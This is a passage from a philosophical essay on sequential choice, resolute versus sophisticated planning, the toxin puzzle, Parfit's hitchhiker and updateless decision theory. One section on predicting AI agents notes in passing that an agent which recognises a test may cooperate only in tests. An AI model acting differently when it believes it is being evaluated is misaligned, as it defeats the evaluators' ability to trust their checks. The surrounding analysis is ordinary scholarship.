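| Beforehand | 1 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
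| At the choice | 1 | (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 |

Beforehand, planning to gamble reduces the probability of getting at least 1 from certainty to 0.99, which lowers the plan's value by 0.0199, while the 0.10 chance of an extra unit adds only 0.01. At the choice, the agent can be certain of a good outcome only by taking the sure 1, but the probability of winning the gamble is so high that squaring it makes little difference.

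These preferences violate the independence axiom. If the 0.89 chance brings 0 instead of 1, the plan to take the sure 1 gives a 0.11 chance of 1, worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and the plan to gamble gives a 0.10 chance of 2, worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The agent now plans to gamble. But the change affects both plans equally, in an event where they have the same result, and under independence such a change should not reverse the ranking.

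Maurice Allais described this pattern in 1953. *Risk and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, observes that a reasonable person might have both preferences, although no assignment of utilities to the prizes makes them consistent with expected utility theory. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, doubt that Buchak's theory can explain these preferences. They argue that the theory applies only when the description of an outcome covers everything the agent cares about, and that it then does not easily produce the usual Allais preferences, partly because a prize of 1 is not a sure thing if the rest of the agent's life remains uncertain. The tree still shows what would happen to an agent with these preferences.

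### Three ways of choosing

A naive chooser picks the plan it now likes best and ignores the possibility that it will later want to deviate. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will prefer later and uses backward induction to rule out plans it will not carry out. Strotz called this method consistent planning and recommended it for an agent that cannot bind itself to its favourite plan. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out even if it would prefer another act when considering only what lies ahead.

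In the original tree, the naive agent plans to take the sure 1 and then takes the gamble. The sophisticated agent also takes the gamble, but expects to. The resolute agent takes the sure 1. Now suppose that before the chance event each agent can pay for a device that will force it to take the sure 1. Prices are in units of utility, and the table shows the values the agents assign beforehand.

| Chooser | Value without the device | Most it would pay | Value if the device costs 0.005 |
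|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.9901 | 0 | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | 0.9901 | 0.0099 | 0.995 |
| Resolute | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither the naive agent nor the resolute agent will pay for the device, because both expect to take the sure 1 without it, though only the resolute agent will. The sophisticated agent buys the device whenever the price is below 1 − 0.9901 = 0.0099. It does better than the naive agent but worse than the resolute agent, which takes the sure 1 without paying for the device.

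However, the resolute agent gives up 0.65 as measured by the preferences it has when it makes the choice. The table supports resolute choice only if the agent's earlier preferences are the right ones to judge by.

### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that is certain to leave it worse off. Usually the agent's preferences run in a circle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade to a computer he prefers. He starts with C and 100 dollars, trades for B, then A, then C again, and ends up with C and 97 dollars.

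The cautious agent's preferences are not circular, but a trader can exploit the agent if it is naive. Suppose it holds a ticket committing it to the gamble if the choice comes up. The trader offers to replace this with a ticket for the sure 1 at a price of 0.005. The agent agrees, because 0.995 is more than 0.9901. If the choice does not come up, the agent has lost 0.005. If it does, the trader offers to sell back the gamble for 0.5. The agent agrees, because the gamble is worth 1.15 to it after the new fee. It has now paid 0.505 and holds the gamble it started with.

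A sophisticated agent that knows about both offers will refuse the first. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some money pumps work on agents with circular preferences even when the agents correctly anticipate every trade.

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, doubts that money pumps matter much. Most people are inconsistent over time, so they may be reluctant to exploit inconsistency in others. Competition between exploiters would drive their gains towards zero, and a victim who noticed the losses could stop trading. These are good reasons not to fear ruin, but the money-pump argument does not need a real trader. It is meant to show that an agent's preferences can lead it to an outcome that is worse by those same preferences.

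### Whether only what lies ahead may count

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, argues that a rational agent cannot have preferences like these. His argument relies on two main requirements. The first is subtree perfectness, which means that what an agent does from any square onwards should not depend on the larger tree. The second is that the agent's choices should depend only on the consequences it can bring about and their probabilities, not on how the tree is laid out.

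The first demand requires the cautious agent to choose the same way in both trees, because the choice between the sure 1 and the gamble looks the same whether the other branch would have given 1 or 0. The second requires it to make the same choice even if it has to decide before the chance event, since the consequences and their probabilities are the same. So its ranking of the two plans cannot depend on what the other branch gives, as the independence axiom requires.

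Etchart-Vincent restates the result for an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. If the agent considers only what lies ahead and treats a chance of a chance as a single chance with the multiplied probability, it will keep to its best plan in every tree if and only if it satisfies independence. If it violates independence, it therefore has to give up one of three things: always keeping to its best plan, considering only what lies ahead, or multiplying probabilities.

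An agent that does not multiply probabilities could first value the gamble at 1.65, as it would when the time came to choose, and then value a 0.11 chance of reaching the gamble. The plan to gamble would be worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, so the agent would prefer the gamble both before and after the chance event. But if someone offered it the same prizes with the same probabilities in one draw, it would value them at 0.9901 and prefer the sure 1. Its choice would depend on whether chance operated in one stage or two. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often do treat staged lotteries differently from single draws, but that giving up the multiplication rule makes the calculations awkward.

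Most of the dispute concerns the demand to consider only what lies ahead. This demand is appealing because nobody can change the past. The resolute agent agrees that the past is fixed, but holds that whether the gamble is worth taking depends on the risks of the whole course of action, including those that turned out well. The theorem shows what follows from disregarding past risks, but it cannot show that the agent must disregard them.

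### Whether foresight is enough

A sophisticated agent considers only what lies ahead and can still violate independence, because it gives up any plan it will not carry out. Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that this leads to bad decisions, because a sophisticated agent with preferences like the cautious agent's can adopt one strategy when another available strategy would be better however things turned out.

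Briggs's case, in which an agent turns down information, can be adapted to the tree. Suppose the agent can either fix its choice before the chance event or wait, see the result and receive a bonus of 0.005. It predicts that if it waits, it will take the gamble, so waiting is worth 0.9951. Fixing on the sure 1 now is worth 1. The agent therefore refuses both the information and the bonus, even though waiting and then taking the sure 1 would give it 1.005 whatever happened.

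Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy when a better one of this kind is available. She accepts that this makes naive choosers with these preferences irrational, but denies that the 1.005 is available to sophisticated ones. On her view, a sophisticated chooser makes no more of a mistake than someone who pays full price for baseball tickets because they have no discount coupon. Briggs replies that the agent can perform each of the acts needed to get the 1.005, and that a strategy can be available without being available at any single time.

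According to Buchak, this depends on what an agent is. On one view, an agent is a series of selves. Each makes its own decisions and can influence later selves only as it might influence other people, by changing their incentives, options or desires. Sophisticated choice fits this view, but then no self can choose the whole strategy. On the other view, an agent is a single thing that lasts over time and can choose a whole course of action. The 1.005 is then available, but the agent should be resolute, because it has no reason to treat its own later act as someone else's.

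She compares the first view to a game between two people, in which one decides whether to accept the information and the other makes the later choice. They end up with 1, although both would prefer 1.005. On the standard view in game theory, neither is irrational, because each does as well as possible given what the other will do. Hedden's comparison of earlier and later selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma leads to the same verdict.

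Buchak is right that Briggs cannot simply combine sophisticated choice with the claim that the better strategy is available. If Professor Procrastinate cannot count "accept and write" as an option because he will not write, the cautious agent cannot count "wait and take the sure 1" either. But this defence leaves an agent that has to treat its later self as an opponent and will pay to avoid free information. Buchak concludes that a theorist who accepts sophisticated choice and thinks it irrational to lose the 1.005 must reject her theory. Someone who accepts the theory can either deny that such losses are irrational or defend resolute choice.

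Briggs also objects that agents with these preferences lose a useful way to simplify decisions. When the cautious agent ranks whole plans, it cannot replace a later choice with the value of that choice's best branch, because the gamble is worth 1.65 on its own but makes the plan that contains it worse.

### The case for keeping to the plan

Edward McClennen defends resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's earlier and later selves. As Etchart-Vincent explains, he needs only a community of interests, in which each self can see that they will all do better if they coordinate and will lose this benefit if they cannot be resolute. He does not assume that a single self persists through the whole plan.

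McClennen's argument that resolute choice benefits both the earlier and the later self works best when the agent can bind itself, but only at a cost. If a binding device costs 0.005, a sophisticated agent buys it and gets 0.995, while a resolute agent gets 1, which both selves prefer. Without the device, a sophisticated agent takes the gamble, which is worth 1.65 to the later self. Resolute choice would give that self only 1, so only the earlier self would gain, and the argument fails. Even when a device is available, the later self does best if the earlier self doesn't buy it and the later self then gambles. The argument therefore requires the later self to be willing to do its part in a beneficial arrangement when it could do better by breaking it.

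Some philosophers think that people cannot make themselves resolute in this way. Jon Elster compares resolve to sleep or spontaneity, which become harder to achieve the more one tries. George Ainslie replies that people make private rules and know that one violation will make the next more likely, so each temptation puts the whole rule's credibility at stake. Such a rule might well help someone who is trying to save every month, but it does little for an agent that will face the choice between the sure 1 and the gamble only once. The few experiments that Etchart-Vincent reviews suggest that people mostly consider what lies ahead and systematically depart from their earlier plans.

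Keeping to a plan looks most sensible in Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive 10,000 dollars, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up one more, yet he would rather stay at 0 than end up in agony at 1,000. He could choose a tolerable setting in advance and stop there, although once there he will prefer the next one. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman object that he does not need a plan, because he only has to stop in good time, whether or not he fixed the stopping point beforehand.

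Mark Machina offers a defence that requires no willpower. He describes a mother with one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another. If the mother considered only what lay ahead, she would apparently have to agree, since she still prefers a toss to giving the gift outright. She refuses because Benjamin has already had his chance. According to Machina, an agent that violates independence takes the risks it has already run into account when it evaluates the rest of a plan. When it reaches the choice, the cautious agent would therefore still compare 1 with 0.9901 and prefer the sure 1.

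The mother's case is easy to accept because fairness explains why the earlier toss matters. Hammond could say that the outcome is Abigail having the gift after a fair toss, not simply having it. It is harder to see why the cautious agent should care about a 0.89 chance that did not come up. If theorists may include such things in the outcome whenever they like, the demand to consider only consequences rules out very little. Buchak raises a similar problem for attempts to redescribe her cautious agent as an expected-utility maximiser. If there are no limits on how finely outcomes are described or what utilities they are assigned, almost any utilities would fit the agent's choices.

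In 1995 Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed an intermediate view, which he called wise choice. A wise agent uses foresight as a sophisticated one does, but allows that adopting a plan may change what it later prefers. If it expects to prefer the sure 1 because it planned to take it, it can adopt that plan and needs no device. If it expects its preferences to stay the same, it should buy the device at any price below 0.0099.

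In an intermediate case, the agent thinks there is an even chance that its plan will have this effect. It then has a 0.005 chance of getting 0 and a 0.05 chance of getting 2, and values its prospects at 0.995² + 0.05² ≈ 0.9925. It should pay up to about 0.0075 to bind itself. This seems better advice than always trusting the plan or always assuming that it will have no effect, because an agent can learn whether its plans influence its later preferences.

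### Irrational, or a change of preference?

Critics of resolute choice pose a dilemma about the agent's later choice between the gamble and the sure 1. If the agent prefers the gamble at that point but takes the sure 1, it acts against its own preference and seems irrational. If it now prefers the sure 1, it is doing what it prefers, but only because its preferences have changed, and that does not defend the ones it had before.

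Some people deny that an agent can choose against its preference, because they take its preference to be whatever it chooses. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, finds this assumption in Elster's work and rejects it. He treats preferences as judgements about which option is better, so an agent can choose against them. A critic can still ask whether an earlier decision could ever be a good reason to do so.

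Verbeek gives the example of Ulysses, an office worker who decides to walk home past a bar without going in, although he expects to prefer a drink with his friends once they call to him. Verbeek thinks this decision can justify going home because Ulysses has reason to trust his present judgement more than the judgement he will form outside the bar. Verbeek contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls repellent but expects to feel differently in a few years. Mark has no reason to think his later judgement will be worse, so he should not resolve to avoid girls for ever.

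This gives the agent that plans to wait for the larger reward some reason to be resolute, if it thinks that nearness distorts its judgement. It gives the cautious agent very little reason, because that agent reaches the choice with the same utilities and attitude to risk as before, and with more information. It has no obvious reason to think its earlier judgement was better.

McClennen and David Gauthier instead answer the critic that an act is rational if it follows from the way of deliberating that best serves the agent's concerns, even if the act itself does not serve them best. But even if it is best to be an agent that keeps to its plans, it may not be best to keep to this particular plan, and the critic can ask why the later self should not make an exception.

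Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that the dispute rests on a mistake about instrumental rationality (taking the best means to one's ends). Decision theorists usually judge an agent's acts by its preferences between outcomes or gambles. Thoma says that arguments for resisting temptation fail by this standard, because resisting means acting against the preferences that define success. She proposes judging acts instead by the agent's more basic desires, which its preferences may misrepresent. Someone with a passing craving can then have a straightforward reason to resist it, and usually needs no special theory of resolute choice.

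She applies the same idea to the independence axiom. On her view, instrumental rationality requires an agent to respect the axiom only if the agent wants dispositions to choose that stay the same over time and across situations. She reaches a similar conclusion about circular preferences. An agent with such preferences could avoid a money pump by acting against them at a crucial moment or by temporarily adjusting them.

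If Thoma is right, taking the sure 1 need not be irrational. The cautious agent might have basic desires that determine how much it wants each prize but not how it should weigh the risks. Preferring the gamble would then be one acceptable way to serve those desires, and sticking to the sure 1 would be another. But this makes resolute choice permissible rather than required, which is less than McClennen wants.

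The other half of the dilemma depends on which preferences the resolute agent wants to defend. Machina's agent has to give up the claim that it would rank the gamble above the sure 1 whatever had happened before. It can keep its ranking of the two plans, and it may never have thought its attitude to a risk should be the same in every context. The critic is right that resolute choice does not save every preference in the example. Someone who wants to keep both the ranking made beforehand and the one made at the choice has to accept the sophisticated agent's losses.

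### An agent with ordinary preferences

None of these conflicts arises for an agent that maximises expected utility and discounts the future, if at all, at a constant rate. In the tree, such an agent values the plan to gamble at 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09, and at the choice it values the gamble at 10/11 × 2, or about 1.82. Both values are more than 1. The gamble's advantage is about 0.82 at the choice but only 0.09 beforehand, because the agent has a 0.11 chance of reaching the choice.

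So naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all act the same way in this tree. Each plans to gamble and then does, and would not pay for a device to make itself do so. It would also have no reason to refuse information offered before it had to choose.

The agent must have these preferences over time as well as over gambles. The agent choosing between rewards of 6 and 10 faced no risk, and its ranking still reversed. If an agent's preferences are stable in both respects, it can evaluate only its present acts and still carry out the plan that looked best at the start. The arguments for resolute choice in this section give it no reason to do anything else. It would need a different reason, such as the toxin puzzle's reward for having an intention that it will gain nothing by carrying out.

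## Commitments that pay off before they are carried out

An agent can have stable preferences and still be unable to follow its best plan. This happens when someone rewards it for having the plan, or for being likely to follow it, and taking the last step would only make it worse off. The proof that acts and plans agree assumes that outcomes depend only on what the agent does, and these cases violate that assumption.

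### A reward for an intention

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers an agent a million dollars if it intends, at midnight tonight, to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner that the agent fully trusts will detect whether the agent has this intention. If the agent does, it will have the money in its account by ten tomorrow morning and will then be free to change its mind and not drink the toxin.

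Suppose the agent would give up 10,000 dollars to avoid the illness. Intending to drink and then drinking would leave it 990,000 better off, so it has every reason to want that plan. Act-based evaluation makes a recommendation at each point:

| Time | Choice | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Before midnight | Intend to drink, or not | Intend, which brings 1,000,000 |
| The next morning | Keep the intention or drop it | Drop it, since keeping it brings nothing more |
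| The next afternoon | Drink the toxin or leave it | Leave it, which saves 10,000 |

The option recommended in the table is to form the intention before midnight to drink the toxin the next afternoon. An agent cannot do this if it foresees that it will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes. It might hope to intend to drink and then change its mind, but Kavka points out that someone who plans to change their mind does not intend to drink, and at most intends to form that intention. So the agent gets nothing, although it would gladly have been ill for the money.

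The contract also forbids the agent to hire a hypnotist, arrange to forget the facts, or sign an agreement that gives all its assets to its least favourite political party if it fails to drink. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under voluntary control. He takes them to be dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, and the prize gives the agent a strong reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. In his view, a bribe cannot make someone intend to do something they have no reason to do, just as it cannot make them believe something without evidence.

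Philosophers disagree about why an agent can't form the intention to drink the toxin. A rival explanation is that intentions depend on beliefs about what one will do, or at least try to do. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* discusses this explanation but rejects it as the ultimate one. The difference would matter for an agent that expected to drink for no good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone with a superstitious fear of being jinxed if they took the money and didn't drink might be quite confident that they would drink, and so form the intention easily. A clear-headed agent that evaluates acts one at a time has no reason to drink and does not expect to.

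### A reward for a predicted act

Few people would pay someone just for intending to do something, but many will do a favour for someone they expect to return it. In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's car breaks down in the desert at night. A stranger could drive him home, and the man promises a reward that he can pay only when they get there. He cannot lie convincingly. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) sets the reward at 1,000 dollars and the value of rescue at 1,000,000. The hitchhiker cares only about getting home and keeping his money, he has no way to bind himself, and the driver cannot punish him for refusing to pay.

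At home, paying would cost the hitchhiker 1,000 and bring him nothing, because he already has what he wanted. Under act-based evaluation, he should therefore keep the money. In the desert, under the same method, he should do whatever will get him into the car, and a sincere promise to pay would work. But he can predict that he won't pay once he is home, so any promise he makes will be a lie, and the driver sees this and leaves without him.

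Greene argues that such cases depend on whether others can reliably predict what an agent will do, and that access to its beliefs or intentions matters only as a means to this. A driver who saw that the hitchhiker sincerely meant to pay, but expected him to change his mind, would have no reason to stop. A driver who saw that he meant to cheat, but expected him to relent, would. Suppose the hitchhiker has a 0.9 chance of rescue if he would pay and a 0.1 chance if he would not. Then

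Value of being someone who would pay = 0.9 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 899,100

Value of being someone who would not pay = 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000

Being a payer can be better even if the driver is much less perceptive than this. If the benefit is B, the later cost is c, and the driver predicts either type of agent correctly with probability r, being a payer is better when r(B − c) > (1 − r)B. This is equivalent to r > B / (2B − c). With these figures the threshold is barely above one half. If the benefit were only twice the cost, it would be two thirds.

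Greene classifies the case as a form of Newcomb's problem. In one version, a psychologist offers someone 1,000 dollars, having already put a million in their bank account if he predicted they would refuse. Causal decision theory weighs outcomes by what an act would bring about, so it recommends taking the thousand. Evidential decision theory weighs outcomes by how likely they are given that the agent performs the act, so it recommends refusing, because a refusal is good evidence that the million is there. But if the person checks their balance before answering, a refusal no longer gives them evidence about the million, and both theories recommend taking the thousand. The hitchhiker at his front door is in the same position as someone who has checked their balance, so neither theory will get him rescued.

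Some defenders of act-based evaluation say that these set-ups reward irrationality. Others say that the hitchhiker does badly because he can't bind himself to pay, and that a rational agent who could bind himself would do so. Greene replies that the driver doesn't care why anyone pays. The driver will rescue a man who would pay because refusing would torment him, and that man is rational by the act-based standard. Greene also argues that the driver isn't penalising the hitchhiker for being unable to bind himself just because that ability would help. Great personal charm would help too, but we wouldn't say that the driver penalises him for lacking it. Greene seems right about the driver, but this leaves open whether paying is rational.

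Greene denies that the toxin puzzle raises the same problem. Greene thinks the agent should acquire the intention before midnight if it can and discard it afterwards, as act-based evaluation recommends. This works for someone who has a pill that produces intentions, but Kavka's contract would presumably forbid the pill, and the agent cannot get the intention by deliberating. The hitchhiker's position is harder, because even a pill would not help if the driver expected its effect to wear off before they reached home.

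### Acts justified by the best course of action

Gauthier argues in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that agents who miss such benefits are mistaken about what counts as a reason. He adapts a case from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help first if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about the neighbour or his own reputation. Once he has been helped, returning the help would be work with no benefit to him. Both men know this, so each harvests alone.

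Gauthier's solution is to evaluate courses of action as wholes. The farmer would do best by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it. Both could happen, but he cannot choose them together, because choosing to give a sincere assurance involves intending to honour it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it. Gauthier holds that this is the farmer's reason for helping when the time comes, and that this reason outweighs the gain from staying at home.

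One might reply that this reason is strong when the farmer gives the assurance but weak once his own crops are harvested. Gauthier answers that a farmer who knew this would expect not to help, and so could not give the assurance sincerely. He can get the benefit only if he believes, when he gives the assurance, that he will have sufficient reason to help later.

That is a good argument about what the farmer has to believe, but the belief might still be false. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) makes this objection to Gauthier's earlier view that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interests. Even if people would do better by believing this view, that is no evidence that it is true. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek reports a related objection by David Velleman. If we pick a theory of rational choice because following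 it is more successful, we are already using some standard of rational choice, and the two sides disagree about that standard.

Parfit also asks when the disposition has to be beneficial. He imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The victim's only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats, so he does. Then the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

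- If it is enough that the victim had good reason to acquire the disposition, then it is rational for him to refuse the coconut and die.
- If the disposition must on balance have made his life go better, he can give up the coconut. But if we add that ignoring threats once saved his life, the view again tells him to refuse and die.
- If the disposition must be beneficial at the time of acting, he can hand over the coconut. But then the view no longer supports keeping promises, because being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating and often stops helping once the other side has done its part.

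Gauthier's 1994 paper allows an agent to change its mind when things turn out significantly different from what it expected. This might let the man with the coconut change his mind, since the threat is a lapse that nobody planned for. The hitchhiker has no such excuse for refusing to pay, because he knew in the desert exactly what he would face at home. The view is therefore more plausible for promises than for threats, but it still needs an argument that the past benefit is a reason to pay.

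### Making oneself irrational

Parfit accepts that the hitchhiker should become someone who would pay, but he denies that this makes paying rational. In an example based on the work of Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has no reason to stay. Taking the drug is rational. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so the burning achieves nothing further. It would be odd to call the burning rational because taking the drug was rational.

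On this view the hitchhiker should, if he can, take a pill that will make him pay, even though paying will then be irrational. He would end up exactly as well off as a follower of Gauthier, who needs no pill and only has to think the matter through. Parfit allows that this might make Gauthier's belief useful to hold, but he doubts that people can adopt a belief just because it would be useful.

Michael Bratman takes a position between Gauthier's and Parfit's. He thinks having a plan creates some rational pressure to stick to it, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he also asks how the agent will see things once the plan is complete. Someone who resists one more indulgence to save for retirement will be glad of it later, whereas someone who drinks the toxin will be ill and know that they would have had the million anyway. So a planning agent that must be able to endorse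 the act when the time comes can resist temptation but cannot plan to drink the toxin, and it will not get the million.

This explains why keeping to a plan seems sensible with the retirement savings and perverse with the toxin. The saver opposes the indulgence before and after, and favours it only at the moment of temptation. In the toxin case, the agent prefers to leave the vial alone when the time comes to drink, and still does afterwards. A drawback of Bratman's condition is that a hitchhiker who followed it would seemingly be left in the desert.

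### Choosing a policy as if nothing had been learned

A resolute chooser who has resolved to pay can get home. But Greene notes that this depends on having made the resolution, and the driver might make the prediction before the hitchhiker has even thought about paying. Christopher Meacham has formulated, but not endorsed, a theory that needs no actual resolution. Under this theory, an agent follows the complete strategy that looks best from its initial credences, whether or not it has considered that strategy before.

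*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar idea. Nesov (2009) described its standard test case in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A reliable and honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails.

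| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 10,000 | −100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that conditions on tails gives heads a credence of 0. Paying is then worth −100 and refusing is worth 0, so it refuses. An updateless agent works out what each policy would bring in every case, including what Omega would do, and weights the results by the credences it had before it learned anything. It then follows the best policy, which is to pay the 100.

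Here the instruction for tails also affects the term for heads, whereas in the job that needs preparation each instruction affected only its own term of the sum. An agent that drops the heads term after seeing tails is no longer maximising the same sum.

*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, explains how the instruction can have this wider effect. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that a good predictor also computes, at least approximately. The agent asks what would follow if that function returned "pay". In the hitchhiker's case, the driver would have predicted payment and stopped. The same reasoning recommends paying Omega when the agent applies it to whole policies and uses the credences it held before the toss. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theory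 recommend refusing.

Omega does not have to predict perfectly for paying to be the better policy. If its prediction is right with probability r under either policy, the expected value beforehand is 5,000r − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − r) for refusing, so paying is better when r is above 0.505.

### Paying for nothing

The main objection is that an agent that pays Omega knows it will get nothing in return. The hitchhiker who pays has at least got home, but the agent facing Omega has already lost the toss, will never receive the 10,000, and only loses money by paying. Nesov rules out other benefits by specifying that Omega will never come back and that there is no parallel world worth caring about in which the coin landed heads. He leaves open whether the agent should pay. According to LessWrong, he also observed that the forum's slogan, that rationalists should win, could be taken as a reason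 to refuse.

Defenders of paying reply that the agent is considering only the tails outcome. Anyone who saw heads and received nothing would wish they had been the kind of agent that pays on tails. Before the toss, such an agent can expect 4,950. But someone who agrees with Parfit can accept all of this and say that it supports having the disposition to pay, but doesn't show that the agent should act on it once the coin has landed.

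In a symmetrical version of the case, Omega asks for 100 however the coin lands, and then pays 10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain 9,900, while one that always refuses gains nothing. This is a better argument for paying than the original case, because the payer is certain to end up ahead, not just ahead on average. It is less clearly an argument for ignoring what one has learned. If the agent knows that it will choose the same way on heads as on tails, its decision to pay is also evidence that it will get the prize, so an agent that conditions on everything it knows might pay too.

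Another weakness of the policy calculation is that it depends on which predictors the agent thought it might meet. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed "No-mega", who gives 10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Other commenters answered that there is no more reason to expect No-mega than a third being who rewards the opposite policy. They may be right, but an updateless agent cannot settle the matter by observing that it has met Omega. It has to rely on its prior credences about strange predictors, and it is hard to say what those should be.

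These arguments establish that an agent able to choose its policy before the toss should choose to pay. They give an agent much less reason to pay if it never made such a choice and has already seen tails.

### Predicting what an AI agent will do

An AI agent is in the hitchhiker's position when someone who can help it can predict whether it will later do its part. To make this prediction, researchers can inspect the model's internal activity for signs of what it intends, although Greene's argument implies that this helps only if the intention is likely to last. They can test the agent on similar bargains in advance, but an agent that recognises a test may do its part only in tests. They can also look at what other instances of the same model have done, since instances with the same learned parameters often behave alike, though different instructions may lead them to act differently. If the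 benefit is large compared with what the agent must later give up, even modestly accurate predictions make it worthwhile to be an agent that does its part.

Unlike the hitchhiker, developers can train the agent before anyone predicts what it will do. Choosing a policy is an ordinary present act for them, and act-based evaluation recommends training an agent that will pay. Parfit could still call the payment itself irrational, but the driver would stop for such an agent.

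Copies also weaken the objection that an agent who pays gets nothing in return. If Omega tosses a separate coin for each of 1,000 instances that follow a policy of paying, the losing instances pay about 50,000 in total and the winning ones receive about 5,000,000. When all the instances work for the same goal, those winnings are real gains for that goal, even though no instance's payment causes another's prize.

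The conflict between plan and act does not depend on a risk of being stopped. The hitchhiker is certain to reach home and still has no reason to pay when he gets there. Adding the risk does not remove the conflict. An agent with a 0.8 chance of still running tomorrow afternoon could plan to drink the toxin if it is still running. The risk lowers the plan's expected loss from 10,000 to 8,000, but in the afternoon the agent would still lose 10,000 by drinking and gain nothing.

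The risk does affect what a promise is worth to someone who performs first. Suppose the trip costs the driver $900, and an agent that would certainly pay if it could has a 0.8 probability of surviving to do so. A promise of $1,000 is then worth only $800 to the driver, who will refuse. Promising $1,250 would bring the expected payment back to $1,000. An agent that would keep the money gains nothing by raising its offer, because the driver expects to receive none of it.

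A driver who judges the agent by its copies has to distinguish those that chose not to pay from those that were shut down first. Suppose that out of 100 earlier copies, 60 paid, 20 chose to keep the money and 20 were shut down before they could choose. The driver can expect 60 per cent of similar copies to pay if the risk of shutdown stays the same. But 75 per cent of the copies that had the choice paid, and the driver should use that figure if the operator has promised to let the next copy run long enough to pay.

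## Intentions that are not reopened at every step

An agent may do well to keep to a plan even if nobody predicts its choices or rewards its intentions, because reconsidering the plan takes time. The example of the job that needs preparation ignored that time. A real agent that reconsidered every decision whenever it learned something would have little time left to act. Michael Bratman based his theory of intention on the limited time agents have to reason, and designers of AI agents have used the theory since the late 1980s.

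### What an intention does

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) treats intentions about the future as a distinct state of mind. Some philosophers instead explain an intention as a combination of beliefs and desires, so that someone who intends to fly home wants to get home and believes that flying will get them there. Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions in advance. Deliberation takes time, so settling a question early lets careful thought guide an act when there is no time to think. People also need to coordinate with each other and among their own activities.

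In Bratman's example, he intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. His other intentions narrow the options. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he has arranged to meet a friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, which he compares by speed, convenience and cost. He does not compare flying on Sunday with staying until Monday, because he has already decided to fly on Sunday. His plans are partial, like Pollock's master plan, and he fills them in as he goes.

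In Bratman's account, an agent's plans must be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs, and the agent must work out the means by the time they are needed. But an intention to fly home, for example, is not an extra reason for flying on top of the desire to get home. Bratman holds that intentions matter because planning helps agents with limited time satisfy their rational desires.

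### Better options that are not worth finding

Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report. It gives the agent's present view of what to do, and the agent has no general reason to follow it if that view turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison can mislead, because it is easy to forget the drawbacks of changing one's mind. Suppose he has decided to go to the theatre, and on the way he learns that a string quartet is also playing. If he would rationally switch to the quartet after reconsidering, this is a "would-change" case. But reconsidering takes time, and he may have fitted other plans around the theatre. If these drawbacks outweigh the improvement, the case is also "not-worth-it", and he does better to go to the theatre as planned.

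For example, suppose the theatre is worth 10, the quartet is worth 12, and the effort of reconsidering subtracts 3. Switching would then bring 12 − 3 = 9, which is less than the 10 from going to the theatre. If the quartet were worth 15, switching would bring 12, and reconsidering would be worthwhile.

The agent may not know what the quartet is worth until it has thought about it, and by then it has lost the 3. Deliberating about whether to deliberate doesn't solve this, since that takes time too. Bratman observes that people mostly rely on habits to determine which news makes them think again.

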